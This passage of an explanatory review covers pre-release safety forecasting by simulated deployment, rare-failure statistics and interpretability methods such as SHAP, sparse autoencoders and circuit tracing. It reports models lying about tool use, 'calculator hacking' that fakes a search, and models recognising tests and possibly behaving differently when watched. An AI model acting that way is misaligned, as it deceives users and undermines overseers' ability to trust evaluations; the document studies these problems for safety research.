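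Earlier evidence was more encouraging. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to answer questions about their own hypothetical replies, such as whether the next number they gave in a sequence would be even. On new kinds of prompts, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. The researchers also trained GPT-4o to predict Llama 3.1 70B's behaviour. Llama predicted itself 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, even though GPT-4o is generally more capable and had seen the same number of examples.

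*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues for this kind of test, holding that a model introspects only if it can beat another model with the same outside information. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence by this standard mixed. It cites a study in which models' judgements about grammar matched their own sentence probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

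Part of the disagreement comes from what the models had to predict. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model can work out its reply to one prompt internally and check whether the number it would give is even. But it can't check the rate at which it gives in to users across hundreds of conversations this way, because no single computation contains that rate. Binder and colleagues' own results fit this explanation, because their models failed to predict properties of long replies such as stories.

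The two groups' findings also differ when fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour. Binder and colleagues found that the model's predictions changed to match. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour, but the training altered that behaviour, so the models partly described how they had behaved before it. What the models learned also did not carry over to other kinds of behaviour.

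### Simulating a release

A company with an earlier model already in use has better evidence than the new model's word. It can give the new model the same conversations and count what goes wrong. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI did this for its GPT-5 series:

1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with the old model, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
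2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before, and add any to the list.
4. Fix the instructions by which another model recognises each kind, and count how often each occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare.

The researchers' main test was to forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, and they added retrospective tests on earlier releases. They registered their first forecasts before GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, but replaced them in April after improving the simulation. By then the conversations they were forecasting had already taken place, although nobody on the team had looked at the results, so the revised forecasts were blind but not strictly ex ante.

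They compared the simulation with OpenAI's standard safety tests, which consist of prompts that caused trouble in the past. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed at least 1.5-fold between one model and the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases (92%) and the standard tests in 7 (54%). Only four of the 13 cases concern GPT-5.4. Three of the standard tests' six misses were ties in which neither model gave any extremist replies. These counted as wrong predictions because the real rate had changed.

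The forecasts of the rates themselves varied in quality. These are some of them, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about the use of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Stating made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

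The first forecast is impressive because the rate had tripled. The last, for calculator hacking, is the worst of the 20. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall, but it tripled, and the predicted rate was 21 times too low.

Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. The simulation came closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was not better. It beat the assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 cases where rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the 9 where they changed less. The forecasts are still useful, because a developer mainly needs a warning about large changes. But the developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change that much, so can't tell which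 forecasts to trust.

Williams and colleagues looked for the cause of the largest errors by running GPT-5.4 on real users' conversations with the same model. The simulated rates still differed from the real ones, so the main cause was the simulation's failure to reproduce the conditions of real use, such as the way tools respond. Without this problem, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect the main fault was a difference in the software that generated the replies, which they say they have since fixed.

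Agents are harder to simulate because they may need to change files or send requests, and nobody wants an untested model to do this on live systems. The team had another model imitate the tools' responses and gave it access to the original conversation and a copy of the code. A model shown one real and one simulated run then identified the real one only about half the time, no better than chance.

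People outside the company don't have its conversations, but they can forecast from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The typical forecast from WildChat was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data.

### When a model recognises a test

Simulation has another advantage over standard tests. A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which makes the test results a poor guide to real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the conversations it takes to be real and in none of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, it will misbehave in 0.2% of them. If it also mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, it will misbehave in 1.9% of real conversations, almost ten times as often. Running more of the same tests would make the developer more confident in the 0.2% figure without bringing it closer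 to 1.9%.

Standard tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts of its own work came from tests. It identified at least 98.9% of transcripts in every group of standard tests, often from obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It also classed 5.4% of real conversations as tests, largely because users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

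The researchers also searched the model's chain of thought for signs that it had noticed it was being tested. In 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment test cases, depending on the group of tests, the model explicitly reasoned that it was being evaluated, compared with 0.018% of cases in real use. Reasoning about how its work would be checked appeared in 62% to 76% of these tests and in 0.12% of real conversations. On all of these measures, the rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones, presumably because the simulations begin with real users' messages.

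These figures show that the model can often recognise a test, but not that it then behaves differently. Monitoring models judged that such reasoning affected decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated conversations. But they had to rely on what the model wrote, and a model could recognise a test without mentioning it. Blandfort and Pawar likewise can't rule out that some of their strongest models, which hardly ever misbehaved in the tests of agents, had recognised those tests.

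### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Even a perfectly realistic simulation will miss failures that are rare enough. If something goes wrong once in 10 million conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in a simulation of a million is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

As with the bank's test of 1,000 conversations, the developer would probably not see the failure. It would occur about ten times a day in a service with 100 million daily conversations.

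A test without failures limits how high the failure rate is likely to be. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the rate were higher than 3/n, a test without failures would have been less than 5% likely. A million conversations without a failure therefore suggest a rate below 3 in a million, which still allows up to 300 failures a day in the service above. To lower the limit to one in 10 million, the developer would need 30 million conversations without a failure.

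This assumes somebody notices every failure. For kinds of misbehaviour not yet on their list, Williams and colleagues assumed only that their search would find any kind that appeared at least ten times. With about 700,000 conversations, and allowing for up to ten new kinds, they could rule out only new kinds that occur more than about once in 35,000 replies.

We can learn more from the same number of prompts by measuring how likely each one is to cause a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a prompt produces a certain behaviour its *elicitation probability*. For a fixed harmful reply, they can calculate this probability directly from the model's token probabilities. Otherwise, they have to sample many replies to the same prompt. Prompts with elicitation probabilities of 0.1% and 0.0001% will both usually look safe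 if the model answers each one once, but the first is 1,000 times more likely to produce the behaviour.

Their method uses the most dangerous prompts in a small set to forecast how dangerous the most dangerous prompt in a large set will be. It relies on extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that describes how the largest values in a sample tend to grow with the sample's size. If p is the elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds, they assume that −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. They estimate this factor from the ten most dangerous prompts in the small set.

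Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts. One in 100 has a probability of at least 0.01%, and the most dangerous one has a probability of 0.1%. The values of −ln p are 9.21 and 6.91, so the factor is 0.75. The developer can then extend the series:

| One prompt in | −ln p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2% |
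| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 5% |

The test probably contained no failures, yet it implies that among a million prompts, one will succeed about once in 20 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several of Anthropic's Claude models. Across all settings, the forecast for the most dangerous prompt was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell-shaped curve to all the prompts. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

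A factor of ten is a wide margin, but an estimate that rough is still much better than none. The method depends on only ten prompts, so an unusual sample can skew the estimate. The researchers checked it only on sets of prompts up to about a thousand times larger than the test set, while a popular service handles billions of prompts. They also assumed that future prompts would resemble the test prompts, which would not hold for attackers who change their approach after each refusal.

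The total risk can be high even if the risk from each prompt is low. If 100,000 prompts each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one such reply is about 63%.

Measuring tiny probabilities by sampling takes more computation than any other step. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number of samples needed by using *importance sampling*. The researchers alter the model's activations to create an unsafe version that gives harmful replies more often, sample from that version, and then correct for the change. Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful reply to a certain prompt 10% of the time, and the original model is 10,000 times less likely to produce those replies, so its rate is about one in 100,000. Getting about ten harmful replies would then take a hundred samples from the unsafe version, compared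 with about a million from the original.

Importance sampling estimates the risk from prompts the developer already has. Williams and colleagues point out that a new model may have new tools or abilities that make new failures possible, and that old conversations may never trigger those failures.

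## Explaining an output by the parts of the input that caused it

Once an output exists, people may want to know what caused it. The simplest answers point to the input. *Feature attribution* divides the credit for an output among the parts of the input, such as the facts in a loan application, the words in an email or the pixels in a photograph. (In this term, "feature" means a part of the input, not a pattern of activations.)

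### LIME: a simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME, which works with any classifier. To explain why a classifier put an email in a certain category, LIME:

1. Makes thousands of copies of the email, each with a random selection of words deleted.
2. Runs the classifier on each copy and records the probability it gives for the category.
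3. Gives each copy a weight, which is larger if the copy is closer to the original.
4. Fits a formula that adds up one number for each word present, using perhaps ten words at most, and matches the recorded probabilities as well as possible. Errors on copies with large weights count most.

The numbers assigned to the words are the explanation. A sum of such numbers can't describe a complicated classifier in general, but it may describe the classifier well for emails similar to the one being explained, just as a straight line can follow a short stretch of a curve.

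In one test, a classifier distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier's accuracy was only 57% on web pages about the same two subjects.

Ribeiro and colleagues also built a bad classifier on purpose, by training it on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. Ten students trusted the classifier, and twelve mentioned snow as a possible clue. After the students saw LIME's explanations, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The explanations helped, but snow is an easy case because it fills a visible patch of the picture. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge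 that LIME, which explains pictures by hiding patches, could not explain a classifier that labels a photograph "retro" because of its overall brown tint.

### Shapley values: sharing the credit

Another popular method borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Suppose a model gives a loan application a score between 0 and 1, based on income and credit history:

| Facts known | Score |
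|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 |
| Income only | 0.5 |
| History only | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.9 |

Learning the income raises the score by 0.3 if we learn it first and by 0.6 if we learn it after the history. The *Shapley value* of income is the average of these two increases, 0.45. Learning the history raises the score by 0.1 if it comes first and by 0.4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.25. The two values add up to 0.7, the difference in score between knowing neither fact and knowing both.

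With M facts, the Shapley value of fact i is:

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

S is a set of facts other than i, |S| is the number of facts in it, and v(S) is the score when we know only those facts. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the facts in which exactly those in S come before i. Twenty facts have about a million subsets, so software usually estimates the sum from a sample.

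In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) developed this idea into SHAP, a widely used method. They showed that only Shapley values meet three conditions: the credits add up to the output, a missing fact gets no credit, and a fact's credit does not fall if the model changes so that the fact contributes at least as much as before in every combination. With its usual weights, LIME does not meet all three.

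### What "not known" means

The uniqueness result assumes that the four scores in the table are already known. But most models can't run with a fact missing, so somebody has to decide how to compute the "income only" score. One option is to fill in a fixed value, such as the credit history of a typical applicant. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) reports that two kinds of averaging are more common. One averages the score over the credit histories of all applicants, and the other only over those of applicants with the same income.

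These options can give different answers, as an example adapted from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, shows. Suppose a model ignores credit history and gives a score of 1 for a high income and 0 for a low one. Half of all applicants have a high income, and they are exactly the ones with a good history. For one of them, the results are:

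| Average over | Neither | Income only | History only | Both | Credit for income | Credit for history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Similar applicants | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With the second kind of averaging, history gets half the credit even though the model never uses it. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) reports the same problem in real data. A diabetes model ignored seven of its ten inputs, but all seven received some credit.

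Janzing and colleagues therefore recommend averaging over everyone, which corresponds to changing one input and leaving the others alone. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the other kind of averaging and used averaging over everyone only as an approximation, so on this view the approximation was better than the definition. But averaging over everyone creates impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment, and the model's scores for them may mean little.

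Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between averaging over everyone and averaging over similar cases depends on whether the reader wants to understand the model, like an applicant refused a loan, or what it was trained to predict, like a biologist studying a disease. They trained a model on real loans and changed up to ten facts about each applicant to the average value, starting with the fact that had the most credit. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they had assigned credit by averaging over everyone. They then simulated how patients' cells would respond to a drug, using 40 of 1,000 real gene measurements, and tried to recover those 40 genes from a model's attributions. Averaging over similar cases worked better here, because it shares credit among genes that vary together, including ones the model left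 out.

*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that averaging probabilities generally gives different attributions from averaging log-odds. If two equally likely histories would give log-odds of 0 and 4, the average log-odds of 2 corresponds to a probability of 88%, but the average probability is 74%.

### Do the maps depend on the model?

Researchers often present an attribution for a picture as a *saliency map*, which highlights the pixels that mattered most. The simplest kind uses the *gradient*, which measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the output. Attackers use the same calculation to design adversarial inputs.

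Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on what the model has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. A map that explains what a network has learned should change in both tests.

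When the network's weights were random, maps based on the plain gradient changed, but maps from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that discards negative effects as it works back through the network. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines in a picture without any trained model.

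*Integrated gradients* adds up the gradients as the picture changes gradually from a reference, such as solid black, to the real one. People could still make out a bird in the map after the researchers had randomised several layers. But when the researchers took into account whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as they began randomising. Judging these maps by eye is therefore unreliable.

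*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that whether a method passes the test depends on the pictures. When each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation passed too. Passing is weak evidence that a map is correct, since the map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. Researchers still use the test; *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to an image classifier designed to show which patches it relies on.

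### Why methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same output. The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on four data sets. One came from COMPAS, a tool US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. That data set had only seven inputs, but 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings of them for several defendants.

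Disagreement was greater for a model that sorted news articles by topic. For most pairs of methods, the lists of the eleven most important words had the same word at the same rank in fewer than 10% of positions. This measure is strict, since some pairs shared many words but ranked them differently. For pictures, LIME and SHAP agreed closely on which patches mattered (a rank correlation of 0.90), but the correlation between integrated gradients and another gradient method was only 0.001 across pixels.

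Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. If a model's score is a weighted sum, the gradient for income is its weight. The Shapley value for income, with the average over everyone as the baseline, is the weight times the difference between the applicant's income and the average. An average income therefore has a Shapley value of zero, even though raising it would improve the score. Krishna and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since plain gradients agreed well with smoothed gradients but poorly with integrated gradients, a method that, like Shapley values, compares the input with a reference.

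Users need to know which question they are asking, but many don't. In a separate survey about how to resolve disagreements between explanation methods, 86% of responses were either an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or an admission that the respondent had no answer.

### When attributions do no better than guessing

A large positive credit for an applicant's income does not guarantee that earning more would raise the score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved this. Suppose two models use only income, and both give a score of 0.2 at the reference income of zero and 0.6 at the applicant's £40,000. SHAP and integrated gradients would give income a credit of 0.4 in both cases. But the score may still be rising at £40,000 in one model, and falling in the other after peaking at £30,000.

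The theorem covers every method that is *complete* and *linear*, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its credits add up to the difference between the output and the average output for the reference cases. It is linear if, whenever the model just adds up separate functions of each input, an input's credit depends only on its own function. Suppose somebody uses such a credit to decide whether the score rises or falls as income increases near the applicant's income. If their rule labels every rising model correctly at least 80% of the time, it will also label at least one falling model as rising at least 80% of the time. The same applies to other questions about how a model behaves near a given case.

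The proof assumes that the input can vary continuously around the applicant's value, with some reference cases outside the range in question. It also assumes that the type of model is flexible enough to take on a wide range of shapes away from that range, as neural networks usually are. Weighted sums are not flexible enough, and attributions do give the right answer for them.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and training might rarely produce such misleading models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight data sets and tested whether explanation methods could tell if increasing an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but every method was close to guessing on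 pictures. The results for tables matter more, because the picture tests were about single pixels, which most users don't want to know about.

They recommend running the model on many altered inputs instead, in effect repeating the counterfactual test. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect with over 90% probability that a model is sensitive to ten watermark pixels, as long as its output can't change too abruptly.

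### "Had your income been higher"

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and explains that it would have approved the loan at £45,000. Software finds such explanations by searching for the smallest change to the application that reverses the decision.

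Anyone who can run the model can check a counterfactual claim without defining "not known". Finding the smallest change still requires a way to compare changes, such as deciding how many pounds of income equal a month of employment. For pictures, the smallest change may be an adversarial pattern too faint to see, which would be a true counterfactual but would explain nothing to a person.

A counterfactual explanation also reveals little about how the model works. One model might approve anyone who earns at least £45,000, while another might require income and savings to total at least £50,000. Under either model, an applicant with £30,000 of income and £5,000 of savings would get the same explanation, that they would have been approved with an income of £45,000. Nor does the explanation guarantee approval at £60,000, unless raising income never turns an approval into a rejection. Wachter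 and colleagues accept this limit because their aim is to help people understand, contest or change a decision without explaining the model's internal logic.

The advice can fail in practice as well. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, consider a model that uses income and length of employment. An applicant who changes jobs to earn more also resets their length of employment, so the bank may refuse them again. An applicant who stays and waits for a pay rise increases both their income and their length of employment, and may need a smaller rise than the one given in the explanation. There are usually several true counterfactuals, so the bank can also choose which one to give the applicant. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes several types of counterfactual explanation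 and finds that nearly all existing tools produce only one of them.

### Models simple enough to read

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that important decisions should not depend on such explanations. If a separate explanation matched the model perfectly, we could use the explanation and discard the model. An explanation that matches 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and users don't know when. It may also match the model's outputs for the wrong reasons. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple model that included race and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

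Rudin's alternative is a model that people can read, such as a short list of rules. Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate on tables of meaningful data, and reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, accuracy differed by at most 1% between types of model. Being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data, which improved the predictions much more than changing the type of model did.

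This evidence is from the 2010s and does not extend to language. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, agrees with Rudin's criticism but replies that nobody can replace a language model with a decision tree. Leonelli proposes using the language model only to extract facts from a text and pass them to a readable network of probabilities, which makes the decision. But translating the text into the network's variables is still unsolved, so the first step would still be unreadable.

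Other researchers are trying to make the language model itself easier to interpret. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an attribution as faithful only if it predicts what happens when someone alters the input or an internal variable, and if training has prepared the model for such alterations. For example, if the test hides words, the model must have been trained on texts with hidden words, so that the test is not out of distribution. This deals with part of the "not known" problem, but it requires control over training, which users of existing models don't have.

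### Attribution for large language models

Researchers still apply several of these methods to large language models. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares some of them on six models. One is *occlusion*, which hides part of the prompt and measures how much less likely the original reply becomes. If hiding "Australia" in "The capital of Australia is" lowered the probability of "Canberra" from 80% to 1%, the word's score would be ln(0.80/0.01) ≈ 4.4. The others include a gradient method and a method that, like LIME, fits a simple model around one prompt.

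Integrated gradients remains a common baseline. *DMDIntel* (2026) found that, on a collection of hateful posts, the method picked out openly abusive words but often missed the context that also mattered. For models available only through a company's interface, *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) tests a version of LIME among other methods. It notes that deleting an important sentence may change little, because the model can produce plausible text from what it learned in training. This is another case of two sufficient causes, here the sentence and the training.

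It is also hard to tell which method is best. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses a typical pair of tests on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. Removing the tokens with the highest scores should make the correct next token much less likely, and keeping only those tokens should leave its probability about the same. Some versions of these tests instead keep or remove each token at random, with probabilities based on its score. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that a method can do well on these versions just by giving every token a high score, because more of the prompt is kept.

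## Explaining an output by the model's internal parts

An attribution may show that the word "Dallas" mattered to an answer, but not how the model used it. To find out, researchers examine the activations between input and output and try to work out what each part of the network contributes. They call this work *mechanistic interpretability*.

The smallest part researchers usually study is the *neuron*. In its simplest form, a neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, which gives its activation. A language model has thousands of neurons in each layer. It keeps a list of numbers for each token, and every layer reads the list and adds to its values. An active neuron adds its own fixed set of numbers, multiplied by its activation. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every possible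 next token.

### Neurons that respond to several things

The easiest way to interpret a neuron is to collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they have in common. In image classifiers, this reveals neurons that respond to curves or dog snouts. But some neurons, which researchers call *polysemantic*, respond to things that seem unrelated. One famous example, in the classifier InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

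The leading explanation has been *superposition*, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. Suppose a layer has only two neurons but needs to represent cats, cars and boats. It can give each concept its own combination of the two activations, so that the three combinations point in directions 120 degrees apart:

- Cat: (1, 0)
- Car: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Boat: (−0.5, −0.87)

To measure how strongly a concept is present, a later layer multiplies the two activations by that concept's two numbers, adds the products and treats a negative total as zero. If the picture shows only a car, the result is 1 for cars and 0 for the others. If it shows a cat and a car, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the result is 0.5 for cats, 0.5 for cars and 0 for boats. The results are exact when only one concept is present and less accurate when several are, so this method works well if concepts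 rarely occur together. But the first neuron responds to all three concepts, so it can't be interpreted on its own.

Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, however. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three other ways they can arise. In one, the network has enough neurons but doesn't give each concept its own neuron. For example, if two neurons represent cats as (1, 1) and cars as (1, −1), a later layer can read the two concepts without interference, even though both neurons respond to both concepts.

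### Sparse autoencoders

If a network does use superposition, researchers need to recover the directions before they can read anything. For this they train a second model, a *sparse autoencoder*, on activations collected from a large amount of text:

1. The first half turns the activations x into a much longer list of feature values, most of them zero and none negative.
2. The second half multiplies each feature value by that feature's direction and adds up the results, which gives a reconstruction x̂.
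3. Training adjusts both halves to lower ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the feature values). The first term penalises a bad reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features.

In the example above, the activations for a car equal one car. They also equal one cat plus two cars plus one boat, because one cat, one car and one boat cancel out. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the feature values add up to 1 in the first and 4 in the second, so training favours the first.

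Someone still has to name each feature, usually by reading the texts that activate it most. The reconstruction also loses information. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, used scaling laws to estimate how much worse a language model's predictions become when the best autoencoders of the time replace one layer's activations with their reconstructions. The predictions usually became as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. The features could therefore have convincing names and still leave out much of what the model uses.

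Sparse autoencoders do worse than even simple methods on the AxBench benchmark, according to *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary by Chris Potts of Stanford University. They can also give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, as Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) note in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*.

### Tracing one answer

In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used similar features to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or it might first have identified the state as Texas and then found the capital of Texas. They worked as follows:

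1. They trained a *transcoder*, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but imitates what the neurons compute from their input, instead of reproducing the activations it receives. It had 30 million features.
2. They put it in place of the model's neurons, ran the prompt and calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output.
3. They discarded the weakest contributions and grouped similar features by hand, which left a diagram small enough to read.
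4. They changed the corresponding activations in the original model to check whether the diagram was right.

In the diagram, features for Dallas and for "state" activated features for Texas. Features for "capital" activated others that make the model more likely to name a capital. Both groups then activated features that make "Austin" more likely. The diagram also had a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used the two-step route and a shortcut at once.

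For the test, the researchers ran a similar prompt about Oakland and recorded the model's features for California. When they replaced the Texas features in the Dallas prompt with these, the model output "Sacramento". Features for Georgia produced "Atlanta", and features for the Byzantine Empire produced "Constantinople", although they had to add the Byzantine features more strongly. If the model had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, replacing the Texas features should have made no difference.

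This is about the best explanation of a language model's output available, but it covers only one word. The method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Even in those cases, the transcoder reproduces the model imperfectly, and the diagram doesn't explain how the model selects which earlier tokens to draw information from. A person needed several hours to understand the diagram for a prompt of a few dozen words.

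### Describing activations in words

A newer method skips the naming of features and produces sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the language model they want to explain. One copy receives the activations for a single token and writes a description of them. The other receives only the description and has to reconstruct the activations. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and adjusts the second to reconstruct better. The researchers measure success as:

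1 − (reconstruction error) / (error from always guessing the average activations)

A score of 0 means the description was useless, and 1 means the reconstruction was perfect.

A description that allows a good reconstruction must carry much of the information in the activations, but people may not be able to understand it. In principle, the two copies could develop a private code in which "rabbit" meant something else. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries of the text leading up to each token, then penalised the describing copy for drifting too far. Training on the summaries alone gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4, and full training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

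To test whether the descriptions mean what they appear to mean, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit before the model had written any of the next line. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then reconstructed activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's activations. When they made the change strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the results were strange, such as a hunger like "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

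Researchers have also used the method to explain a real fault. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such case, the descriptions repeatedly referred to the user's first language as Russian. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed this to champagne. The descriptions helped them find training examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had not. This explanation is more convincing than the descriptions alone because anyone with the training data could check it.

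Without such a check, relying on the descriptions is risky because they can include false details. If a text mentions a dynasty, for example, the description may name a king who does not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions usually get the theme right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs over several neighbouring tokens. They therefore read the descriptions for themes.

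A reader can catch a false claim about a king by checking the text, but a description that says the model suspects it is being tested is much harder to check. The researchers acknowledge that they have no independent record of what the model suspects. They found that such descriptions were more common in tests than in real use, and less common when they made the tests more realistic. This supports using the method to compare groups of conversations, but gives less support for trusting any single description.

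### Words a model is ready to use

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, also from Anthropic, looks for the part of a model's activations that the model can report. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace in the brain, where many separate processes can use it.

The study's tool, the *Jacobian lens*, relies on the same kind of calculation as training. For each layer, the researchers work out how a small change in the activations h would alter the activations in the final layer, for the current token and all later ones. They average this over a thousand prompts, which gives one large table of numbers, J. They can then read any activations with the formula:

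lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here norm rescales the numbers, W is the model's table for turning final activations into token scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that these activations tend to make the model write, now or later. The averaging removes effects that are specific to one prompt.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it wrote only the numbers. The lens showed "halfway" and "done" as the count progressed, along with words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". These readings don't prove that the representations affect what the model does, so the researchers also altered them. When they suppressed the representations, the model could still write fluently and make many simple inferences, but it did worse at complex reasoning.

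In another experiment, they trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in uninterrupted conversations. Words such as "honest" now appeared in the lens during those conversations, and removing the corresponding representations undid most of the improvement.

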